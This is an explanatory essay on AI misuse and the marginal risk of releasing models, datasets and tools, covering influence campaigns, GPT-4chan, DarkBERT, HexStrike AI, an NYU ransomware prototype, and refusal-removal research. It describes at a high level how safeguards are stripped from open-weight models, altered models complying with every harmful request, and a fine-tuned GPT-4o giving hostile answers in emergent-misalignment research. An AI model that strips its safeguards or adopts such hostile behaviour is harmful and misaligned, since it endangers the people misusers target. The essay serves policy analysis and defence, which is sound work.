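NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the group used ChatGPT mostly to write updates for its superiors, and that AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. In one update, the operators described posing as a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

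Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare the pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. The group also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anybody liked or answered.

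OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few score above 1 or 2, but the operation Dark Clark received a 5 and Bogus Bylines a 4. The ratings reflect how far the messages spread and whether journalists and officials responded. They don't measure changes in opinion or how much AI contributed to the result.

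Much of Dark Clark's success came from methods that don't require a language model. The Peruvian schools acted because they believed an education authority had contacted them, and the think tank was credible because real people did its research. OpenAI noted that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The operators' updates are also an unreliable record of their success, since OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused.

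AI probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped them write articles that editors accepted as authentic, and that a similar group would have struggled to do this a few years ago. AI improved the deception in this case, where fluent English was an obstacle, but the articles still drew few comments or reactions from readers.

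A convincing front can also fail to find an audience. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the institute's research papers, its own index and its list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. The institute's posts still reached few people.

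### Attention, opinion and votes

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. Counting uses of AI doesn't answer it, because some uses may make a propaganda office more efficient without persuading anyone outside it. DiResta describes, for example, Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

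*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will write content for influence operations, cites experiments in which AI-generated content shifted people's attitudes. But participants in an experiment read the text because researchers asked them to. A propagandist has to get people to notice the text among everything else on their screens, and may face others arguing against it.

Evidence from elections is weaker still. Shortly before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) found several Russian operations at work there but judged them unlikely to have substantially shaped opinion, and found only limited evidence of a meaningful effect on how people would vote. The assessment did not isolate the contribution of AI.

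Researchers at Clemson have instead measured attention, and two of them explain the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 false stories about luxury purchases by President Zelenskyy, which Storm-1516 spread over about a year and a half. Each story contained a word that people rarely used in connection with him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could measure what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained that word. In the week after a story appeared, that share averaged about 8 percent.

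The effect is substantial, and Linvill argues that it can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake what people discuss for what people believe. But posts that mock or debunk a story also count toward it. The researchers chose well-documented stories with distinctive words, so the average may not hold for everything the campaign planted.

This result and the research on CopyCop both concern Storm-1516, but together they don't show that open-weight models captured 8 percent of a conversation. The stories in the Clemson study spread mainly through social media influencers who worked for the campaign, whereas Icard and colleagues studied articles on French websites. Neither study shows how far the stories would have spread if people had written all the articles.

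### Why hosted models dominate the record

Most documented cases involve ChatGPT or Claude, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their customers do. OpenAI could read Dark Clark's discussions of wages, hiring and firing. When a group uses a downloaded model, no company has a log of its prompts, so investigators have to work from the published text, the websites and any mistakes the operators make.

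CopyCop's mistakes were unusually helpful. A more careful group would have deleted the leaked instructions before publication, and Icard and colleagues note that an article without leaks was not necessarily written by a person. A fraudster who uses a local model in private conversations leaves even less evidence, because only the victims see the messages.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can distort the record. Let H be the true number of operations on hosted models and L the number on local ones, and let p and q be the chances that an operation of each kind becomes public. Then:

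reported hosted cases / reported local cases = (H / L) × (p / q)

Suppose 100 operations use hosted models and 100 use local ones, and that 20 percent of the hosted operations become public but only 1 percent of the local ones. The public will hear of 20 hosted cases and one local case, although the two kinds are equally common. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the published counts can't be corrected. The missing logs are also not evidence of a large hidden problem, because investigators would find few local cases if local misuse were rare.

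Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones it had identified. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also consists of case studies, including some of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. Such reports are good evidence of how people can misuse a hosted model, but not of how often they do. The companies have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot check what the reports leave out.

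Even for hosted models, the record is incomplete. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so Dark Clark's operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The investigation of the Cambodian scammers began with a tip from WhatsApp. In another case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

CopyCop is good evidence that a propaganda network can operate using open-weight models, even small ones, since the three suspected models have about 8 billion parameters each. The two false fronts show that an operation can reach officials and editors without open weights. The published cases don't show whether open or hosted models cause more harm, or whether harm would fall if developers stopped publishing weights. CopyCop's operators might have used a hosted service instead and accepted a higher risk of discovery. Past cases also can't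 establish the marginal risk of a particular release, meaning how much harm it would add.

OpenAI closed the accounts behind Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. The 84 French websites that Icard and colleagues studied have also shut down, but if CopyCop did run its own models, its operators still have them.

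## What checkpoints, datasets, tools and written methods each offer a misuser

CopyCop's operators seem to have used models that others had already trained and perhaps stripped of refusals. They would have had far more work to do with only a paper on how to remove refusals. A release's usefulness to a misuser depends on the kind of artefact as well as its subject, and a team can decide separately about each artefact from a project.

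Suppose a team studying scam letters produces a paper on which arguments persuade victims to pay, a collection of 10,000 real letters, a program that sends test scams to a company's own staff, and a model trained on the letters. A fraudster who reads the paper still has to write the letters. The collection supplies letters, although spam filters may already recognise them. The program sends them, and the model writes new ones for as long as the fraudster wants them.

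Defenders use the same artefacts differently, so a version that is much less useful to a fraudster may serve defenders just as well. A company can train its staff with a few dozen good examples, so it doesn't need a model that can write a million.

| Artefact | What it saves a misuser | What the misuser still needs | Weaker version that may serve defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Training data, computing and most of the skill | A computer that can run it, and a way to deliver the output | A model that sorts text but cannot write it, or a sample of output |
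| Dataset | Collecting and labelling examples | Skill and computing for training, unless the examples are useful as they are | Totals, a sample, or a copy without the sensitive parts |
| Tool | The skill of joining separate steps together, and time | Targets, and often access to a model | A version without its most dangerous function, or advice on detecting it |
| Written method | Finding out what works | The skill to turn it into code, and something to use it on | The result without full instructions |

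A checkpoint usually takes the least work to use, and a written method takes the most. But a checkpoint becomes less attractive as better models appear, while a method may work on future models. Individual artefacts can be exceptions, as two models trained on unpleasant text show.

### GPT-4chan, a ready-made writer of abusive posts

In June 2022, the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher put GPT-4chan, a language model, on Hugging Face. It writes in the style of /pol/, a 4chan message board notorious for racist and extremist posts. According to *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, Kilcher trained a public model on a public dataset of more than 134 million posts. The public model was GPT-J, which WormGPT's creator reportedly used a year later.

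Kilcher also ran bots on the board without telling its users. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that they made over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Fortune (2022) explains that some posts were blank because the bots couldn't attach pictures. Even so, Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports that many users took about two days to realise something was wrong. Days after Kilcher switched the bots off, people on the board were still accusing each other of being bots.

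Kilcher told Motherboard, in an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he was not an academic and that the project was a prank. He published the model but kept back the program that ran the bots, so anyone who downloaded the checkpoint could generate abusive posts but had no means of getting thousands of them past 4chan's defences. The posting program may be more useful than the model to someone who wants to flood a forum, although a competent programmer could write another.

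On the Hugging Face page for *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Kilcher asked his critics to name a concrete harm that people could not also cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He had a point about GPT-J. Both GPT-J and the training posts were public, so the checkpoint saved a misuser only the training run, though many trolls lack the skill and computing power to do one. The comparison with a list of swear words is much weaker, because a list could not have passed for a forum user for two days, as his bots did.

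Other researchers objected mainly to the experiment. Fortune quotes Lauren Oakden-Rayner as saying that it would never pass a research ethics board, because the bots posted discriminatory comments where minors and members of the targeted groups could read them, and nobody had consented. That objection would still apply if Kilcher had deleted the model afterwards. Fortune reports that critics also condemned his separate decision to publish it. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it.

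People downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face cut off access. Kilcher said his critics had shown "zero instances of actual harm". He could not see what people did with their copies, so this is weak reassurance, but the download count isn't evidence of harm either.

The release of GPT-4chan had some research value. AI Business reports that the model scored better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of how truthfully a model answers questions. That odd result is worth checking, and outsiders need some access to the model to do so, but a hosted copy would have been enough. A team building a hate speech filter could have used a fixed sample of the model's posts, or the real posts, which were already public. Full publication gave defenders very little beyond what these alternatives would have provided.

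### DarkBERT, a model that reads criminal text

A model can learn from criminal material without being much help to criminals. *DarkBERT* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that researchers at the South Korean security company S2W and the university KAIST trained on pages from the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software such as Tor. They collected about 6.1 million pages, removed duplicates and pages with little content, and used the rest to further train RoBERTa, an existing public model.

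DarkBERT belongs to an older family of language models that learn by filling in missing words. S2W explains that such a model identifies words in their context, whereas a GPT model produces the next words one at a time. With some extra training, DarkBERT can sort pages or flag suspicious ones, but it is no use for writing scam letters. A criminal could in principle use it to find stolen data on forums more quickly, but that would help them much less than a chatbot that writes malware.

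S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023) reports that training took about 15 days on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and offers the model on request so that others don't have to repeat the work. The training used about 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, but it would have more trouble collecting the training text, which S2W could gather because it specialises in monitoring the dark web.

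The team tested whether defenders gain anything over ordinary public models. The scores below combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that the model was right to flag, and recall is the share of relevant items that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | Best ordinary model | DarkBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting dark web pages by topic | 93.3 | 94.3 |
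| Spotting sites where ransomware gangs leak stolen data | 70.8 | 84.1 |
| Spotting important threads on a hacking forum | 28.8 | 54.2 |

Ordinary models sort pages by topic almost as well as DarkBERT, but they are much worse at finding important forum threads. DarkBERT found 45 percent of these threads, compared with 22 percent at most for the ordinary models. An analyst still could not rely on DarkBERT alone, since it missed more than half. Its two larger gains also came from small tests, one with 105 pages from leak sites and the other with 249 important threads, which two specialists had picked using their own judgement.

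Jin and colleagues trained one version of the model on the original text and another after masking details such as email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network). They planned to release only the masked version, because a model can reveal private information from its training text. They also decided not to release the training text. In the page-sorting tests, the two versions scored within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, so defenders lost almost no performance on that task by having only the masked version.

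By August 2023, the criminal advertising FraudGPT claimed to have access to DarkBERT. Dark Reading reported in *'DarkBERT' GPT-Based Malware Trains Up on the Entire Dark Web* that the seller planned one chatbot based on that Korean model and a second, unrelated product also called DarkBERT. A researcher at the security company SlashNext speculated, according to eSecurity Planet, that somebody had obtained the real model by pretending to need it for research.

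There are good reasons to doubt the seller's claim to have DarkBERT. Datanami (2023) noted that nobody knew whether the seller had the model, and that underground forums had plenty of advertisements for such products but hardly any user reviews. The same seller's FraudGPT login did not work when Cisco Talos tried it. DarkBERT is also poorly suited to powering a chatbot because it was not built to generate text. But its name was useful for publicity, as S2W counted hundreds of social media posts about the model within a week.

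Stricter rules about who received S2W's model could not have stopped a seller from using its name, because the seller could take the name from a news story. But S2W gave access on request, a form of gated access, so unlike Kilcher it had a list of recipients to check if a copy ever turned up for sale.

### Datasets that train models and lists that find them

Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on /pol/ posts that academics had published in 2020. Researchers can use the same collection to study hate speech, but it also let him train a model to imitate it. To be useful in this way, a dataset needs only many examples of the behaviour somebody wants a model to copy, not instructions. The two collections of dark web pages that Jin and colleagues used for their page-sorting tests come with more conditions, since their creators share them only on request and only for academic research.

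Reading a dataset does not always reveal how training on it will change a model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The retrained model gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers rewrote the requests in the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

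The researchers published the examples. In their paper, they call a full explanation of the effect an open challenge, and other groups could work on it much more easily with the same data. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within months and reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse it.

A fraudster who wanted an uncensored model would gain little from these 6,000 examples, because the model retrained on them still refused most plainly harmful requests. Sabotage is a more plausible misuse. Someone could train a coding assistant to leave weaknesses in its users' software and then present it as an ordinary one. The dataset would save that person the work of preparing examples, but another language model could write similar ones cheaply.

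Repeating the experiment exactly requires all 6,000 examples, but a handful is enough to understand the result. A team can also put data of this kind in a password-protected archive and print the password beside it. This delays researchers by a few seconds and makes the automated programs that gather web pages for training future models less likely to collect the data.

The survey of uncensored models on Hugging Face raises a different problem because its most obvious product is a list of those models. Once a venue accepted their paper, Lin and colleagues planned to publish the list, the scripts behind it, the uncensored datasets they had identified, a catalogue of applications that use the models, and a set of test questions and answers that uncensored models had generated. They argued that the benefits to society "substantially outweigh" a small added risk. They had worked from already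 public descriptions and proposed no new way to make an uncensored model. They added that earlier research on cybercrime had also named malicious services openly.

The list itself helps defenders more than misusers. Somebody who wants an uncensored model needs only one, and most are easy to find because their makers advertise them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026. To review such models, a hosting site has to find all of them, including unlabelled ones. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a model takes at least 10 minutes. At that rate, a single machine would need about 119 days to install the 17,104 models in their network, not including testing.

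The test questions and answers deserve more caution. A test of how readily a model answers harmful requests needs only the questions and a way of scoring the responses, and a collection of harmful answers could be used to train another model not to refuse. The team could publish the questions alone and give the answers to researchers who explain why they need them. It could also leave out the scores of individual models, since with a ranking a misuser would know which of the thousands of models to download first.

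Lin and colleagues had already reported their findings to Hugging Face and five other hosting sites. Two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, welcomed the work and promised to improve their services. The hosting sites were best placed to act, and they therefore didn't need a public list. Such a list would mainly help outsiders check the research and see whether the sites kept their promises.

Hashing the model names in a public list would not hide them. A hash is a code that is easy to calculate from a name but hard to turn back into it. The names of all the models on Hugging Face are public, so anyone could hash each one and look for matches. Publishing the scripts while withholding the list has a similar weakness, because a patient reader can run the scripts and rebuild most of the list.

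### HexStrike AI and the university ransomware

Security professionals test defences by attacking them, so criminals can use many of their tools unchanged. HexStrike AI, which the developer Muhammad Osama released for free in 2025, connects a language model such as Claude or GPT to more than 150 security programs. The model chooses which programs to run and reads their results. Osama built it for penetration testers, whom organisations pay to look for ways into their systems.

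The security company Check Point reported in *Hexstrike-AI* (2025) that within days users of underground forums were discussing how to use the tool against newly announced flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage network traffic and remote access. Some claimed to have succeeded. Check Point relied on forum posts, and people on such forums have reasons to exaggerate, so the report is better evidence that criminals were interested in the tool than that they broke into systems with it.

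HexStrike AI controls programs that were already available, and a skilled attacker could run them one by one. The tool saves time and reduces the skill needed to combine them. Saving time matters a great deal just after a company announces a flaw, when attackers try to exploit it before customers install the fix. A tool that shortens an attack from days to minutes can help attackers do real damage in that period, even if it adds no new ability.

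Defenders also have to act quickly, and they benefit from the same speed. But a company can often find out whether it has a particular flaw by checking which version of the software it runs, and a scanner can do that without exploiting the flaw. Penetration testers do need to exploit flaws, because their clients want to know how far an intruder could get. Osama said in response to the reports that HexStrike AI included no ready-made attacks on unknown flaws, and that he had held back a version that could draw on current information about vulnerabilities. This was a sensible compromise, since that version would have been most useful to criminals in the days after a flaw was announced.

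The second tool, a prototype from New York University, reached the public by accident. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses a language model to carry out a ransomware attack, from looking through a victim's files to writing the ransom note. The program contains written instructions, which the model turns into code during the attack. The researchers wanted to show defenders what such an attack would look like before criminals built one.

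During testing, the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products and shares them with security companies. The Slovak company ESET found it there and, in August 2025, announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, naming it PromptLock. The news spread widely before the university explained where the file had come from. ESET had seen no attacks that used it, and the university said the prototype did not work outside the laboratory.

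The paper estimates that one complete attack uses about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and costs about $0.70 at commercial prices. Using an open-weight model avoids that charge. The estimate covers only the model's work, and a criminal would still have to get into the victim's network and negotiate the payment. The prototype would mostly save programming, which criminals can already avoid by renting finished ransomware from other criminals.

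Most defenders need to know what behaviour to watch for and don't need the program itself. The paper describes the traces that such an attack leaves on a computer. Antivirus companies may want to run a sample, which a team can send them directly.

ESET's mistake did little harm beyond some embarrassment and a few alarming headlines. The researchers could easily have prevented it by testing the file on their own machines, or by putting a plain notice inside it with the university's name and an email address. A team that uploads a file to a scanning service has released it to everyone with access to that service's collection, even if the team considers the upload part of an experiment.

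### A published method and what grew from it

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended on one internal feature. Without it, the models answered most requests they would otherwise have refused. The researchers also published their code.

The researchers argued that their paper did not create a new danger because people already knew how to remove refusals by fine-tuning. They acknowledged that their method was simpler and put its cost at less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. In their view, this "marginally lowers the bar" without substantially changing the risk of publishing weights. They also thought policymakers should know how fragile the safeguards were. Otherwise, anyone who believed that refusal training reliably prevented misuse of a published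 model would keep basing decisions on a false assumption.

Their argument about fine-tuning is strong for skilled misusers, who gained a cheaper way to do something they could already do. Unskilled misusers could not have followed the paper, but they benefited later, when other developers built the method into free tools that automate it. The developer of one such tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". People who cannot use these tools can download a model that someone else has altered. Each step reduced the skill required, and the original researchers controlled only the paper's publication.

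It is hard to say how much of today's supply comes from the paper, because people made some of the 6,500 labelled models in other ways. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, models fine-tuned or trained on uncensored data outnumbered those with directly edited weights by about three to one. Without the paper there would still be plenty of uncensored models, though perhaps fewer versions of the largest ones, which are expensive to fine-tune.

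The researchers' other judgement became outdated sooner. They wrote in 2024 that the risk from the models of the day might be fairly low but could soon become significant. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Anyone who publishes a method for altering models therefore has to consider the models that will exist in two or three years, which is far harder than testing an existing checkpoint.

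Defenders have used the finding too. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to protect a model against this kind of alteration. On one Llama 3 model, the method cut the standard attack's success rate from 85 to 1.8 percent, and across six model families it kept the rate below 10 percent. An automated tool still succeeded 18 percent of the time, down from 88.7 percent. Fine-tuning remains another way to remove refusals.

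A less detailed paper would probably have served defenders badly. The researchers could have announced the result and sent the details only to the companies that make models. But those companies could not have repaired the weights they had already published, and outside researchers such as the Carnegie Mellon group would have had less to work with. Withholding only the code would have hurt defenders less. It would have slowed the people who built the public tools, though probably not for long, since the paper explains the method in enough detail for a skilled programmer to recreate the code.

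Arditi no longer sounds certain about where the method has led. When asked about the altered models on Hugging Face in November 2026, he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that Arditi would like research into ways for users to adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its restrictions.

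The other people in these two articles disagree more about the altered models than about the paper. The tool's developer says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits because nobody controls a model after its release. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone. A team that publishes a method can maintain that distinction by not uploading the altered models it made. Readers can still check the finding against the original models, and anyone who wants an altered model has to make it or get it elsewhere.

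## Estimating what a release adds

Kilcher was arguing about marginal risk when he compared GPT-4chan with GPT-J, as were Arditi and colleagues when they compared their method with fine-tuning. Such arguments are easy to make because whoever makes them can choose the comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more disciplined framework for assessing marginal risk. The framework is designed for open-weight models, but most of it also works for a dataset or a tool.

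### The six steps

An assessor starts by identifying who would misuse the release, what resources they have and what they would do with it. The description has to be specific enough to assess, such as "a gang with one good computer that sends false invoices to accountants" rather than just "scammers".

The assessor then describes the world without the release. They estimate how much of this harm already happens, then work out how well existing defences, such as spam filters and laws, deal with it.

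The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk by comparing what misusers could do with the release to what they could already do with a web search, existing software or a hosted model. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since people get around their safeguards too.

Next, the assessor considers how easily defenders could respond to any added risk, perhaps by using the same model. Finally, the assessor writes down the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will become cheaper to run.

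Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the studies could not show by themselves that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong. Their own provisional assessments varied widely by type of misuse. In 2024, they judged that open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could run a suitable image model at home, while making such images in Photoshop takes skill.

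The concern about phishing is that a low-skilled scammer could plan a campaign and have a model write the emails. Phishing is already very common, and email services and operating systems have filters that work on both human-written and machine-written messages. The 2023 study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed did not examine whether a model's emails would get past those filters. Later trials have shown that people click on such emails, but not how much more money scammers make. Defenders can use language models to improve their filters, though by how much is uncertain. The concern also assumes that writing holds scammers back, which is more plausible for tailored emails than for bulk ones.

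The propaganda threat is an office that wants to produce a lot of text cheaply. Governments already ran such offices with human writers, and social media companies can remove fake accounts based on their behavior, whether a person or a model writes the posts. The 2023 study of propaganda showed that models make writing cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues reply that distribution, which includes maintaining fake profiles and avoiding moderation, probably costs far more than writing. CopyCop has since provided evidence that propagandists use open-weight models, but not that this helps them reach more people. The main uncertainty is whether producing more text helps propagandists.

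A team that completes all six steps still doesn't know whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only risks somebody has thought of.

### A formula for fraud

For fraud, a team can turn the fourth step into a rough calculation:

added yearly harm = misusers × messages each sends × rise in the share that succeed over the best available alternative × average loss

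| Part | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | People or gangs who would use the release for fraud | 200 |
| Messages each sends | Scam messages per misuser per year | 50,000 |
| Rise in the share that succeed | Share of messages that lead to a payment with the release, minus the share with the best alternative | 3 in 10,000 minus 2.9 in 10,000 |
| Average loss | Money lost per successful message | $500 |

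These misusers send 10 million messages a year. The release raises their success rate by 0.1 in 10,000, which adds 100 victims and $50,000 of harm. If the team forgot about the alternative and counted every victim of a message written with the release, it would estimate 3,000 victims and $1.5 million of harm, 30 times as much.

The alternative matters most because the formula subtracts its success rate from one that may be very close to it. If the team's estimate of the average loss is 5 percent too low, its estimate of the added harm is about 5 percent too low. But if the alternative succeeds 5 percent less often than the team assumed, the added harm rises from $50,000 to $122,500, and if it succeeds 5 percent more often, the release adds nothing.

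Estimates from real data can be just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. In the 2024 phishing trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, AI-written emails drew as many clicks as experts' emails and far more than generic ones. Using AI would therefore raise the click rate by 42 percentage points for a scammer who would otherwise send generic emails, but not at all for one who can already write like an expert.

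Misusers differ in what they could do without the release, so a single average of what it adds can mislead. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use what a team publishes but could not have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. Code helps less skilled people, because experts can often rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. A team can estimate what the release adds separately for beginners, ordinary gangs and well-funded groups, and then add up the results.

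The simple formula also has a gap, which is serious for language models in particular. It uses the same number of messages with and without the release, although the clearest benefit of these models is that they make production cheaper. Let m be the number of messages one misuser sends and s the share that succeed, with 1 marking the values with the release and 0 those with the alternative. The extra successes are then:

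m₁s₁ − m₀s₀ = m₁(s₁ − s₀) + (m₁ − m₀)s₀

The simple formula covers only m₁(s₁ − s₀), the gain from better messages. It leaves out the gain from sending more of them, which is (m₁ − m₀)s₀. Suppose a tool doesn't improve the messages but lets each of the 200 misusers send 60,000 a year instead of 50,000. At the old success rate of 2.9 in 10,000, the extra messages would produce 580 more victims and $290,000 in losses, compared with $50,000 from slightly better writing. The true figure would probably be lower, since scammers try the most promising targets first. A release could also attract people who would not otherwise have tried fraud, whose success rate without it would be zero.

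Propaganda doesn't fit the formula well. A team could count readers instead of payments, but there is no agreed way to put a value on one more person reading a false story.

### When publication helps defenders more

The formula covers only misuse, but publication can also reduce harm by helping defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe studied this after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the maker. For example, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code. The team argued that malicious people would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

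Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of a release on attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, as well as how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

These tests favor disclosing software flaws. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection.

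Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and a lock it opens. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. Fraud is similarly hard to prevent, because apparent gullibility is often the ordinary trust that people need in order to work together. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody would want to remove.

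Detecting machine-made text or speech is only a partial solution. A company might have to monitor all its phone calls to catch one fake voice, and would sometimes flag real voices by mistake. Publishing a detector can also help attackers, who can test their messages against it. When Grover's creators used a detector to filter out the articles it caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

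Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical, without measurements, and they set aside the other benefits of open research. Some human weaknesses can be fixed, as software can, so the contrast between the two can be overstated. If a company requires a phone call to a known number before it pays into a new bank account, even a perfect false invoice fails. But every company has to adopt that rule separately, and following it takes time at every genuine change of account, whereas most users can install a software patch with almost no effort.

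Whether to publish a collection of scam letters therefore depends in practice on who could build a defence from it. If only a handful of email providers could, the team can send them the collection directly. Publishing it makes more sense if many unknown defenders could use it.

### Many small additions

Even correct estimates of marginal risk can lead to bad decisions when each team considers only its own release. Each release adds to the tools already available, so the next team measures its added risk against a higher baseline. Suppose 2 in 10,000 scam messages succeed, and 15 successive releases each raise that rate by 5 percent. Each team can truthfully report a small increase, but together the releases more than double the rate, to about 4.2 in 10,000.

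The arithmetic of marginal risk isn't at fault here. If s₀ is the original rate and s₁, s₂ and so on are the rates after each release, the separate increases add up exactly to the total:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Approving every release that adds less harm than some limit leaves nobody responsible for the total. The problem is worse when two laboratories are about to publish similar models, because each can argue that its release adds nothing beyond the other's, and then neither counts the harm.

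Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", and to judge the whole family of models and methods that may follow from a paper. For example, some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to direct, but later models soon began to make this easier.

One reply to the objection is that defenders' abilities accumulate too. Kapoor and colleagues expect defences to change in response to new risks, sometimes with the help of open models. If filters improve as fast as scam letters do, 15 releases may leave the scams' success rate unchanged. This reply is convincing where defenders can adopt improvements quickly, but weaker for defences that depend on millions of people changing their habits.

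Hosted models also raise the baseline, so it would rise even if open ones were withheld. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports tests of hacking ability in which the most capable models were consistently closed. Recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A criminal who can get past a hosted model's safeguards therefore benefits from progress even if nobody publishes weights, although the model's owner can close the criminal's account.

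Another reply is that restraint cannot work in the long run. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen computer security instead. That is a good argument against relying on permanent secrecy, but a delay can still be useful if defenders can use the time. Software companies can use six months to fix flaws, but it is less clear what potential victims of romance scams would do.

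A field-wide rule that treated every release as the start of a dangerous series would block many harmless ones. A reasonable compromise is for a team to estimate the added harm twice, once against today's alternatives and once against those available a year earlier. If only the second estimate is large, harm is building up across releases, and the team should discuss this with others who publish similar work.

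### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 gave outsiders an unusually good chance to compare forecasts with what happened. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. It then published them under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

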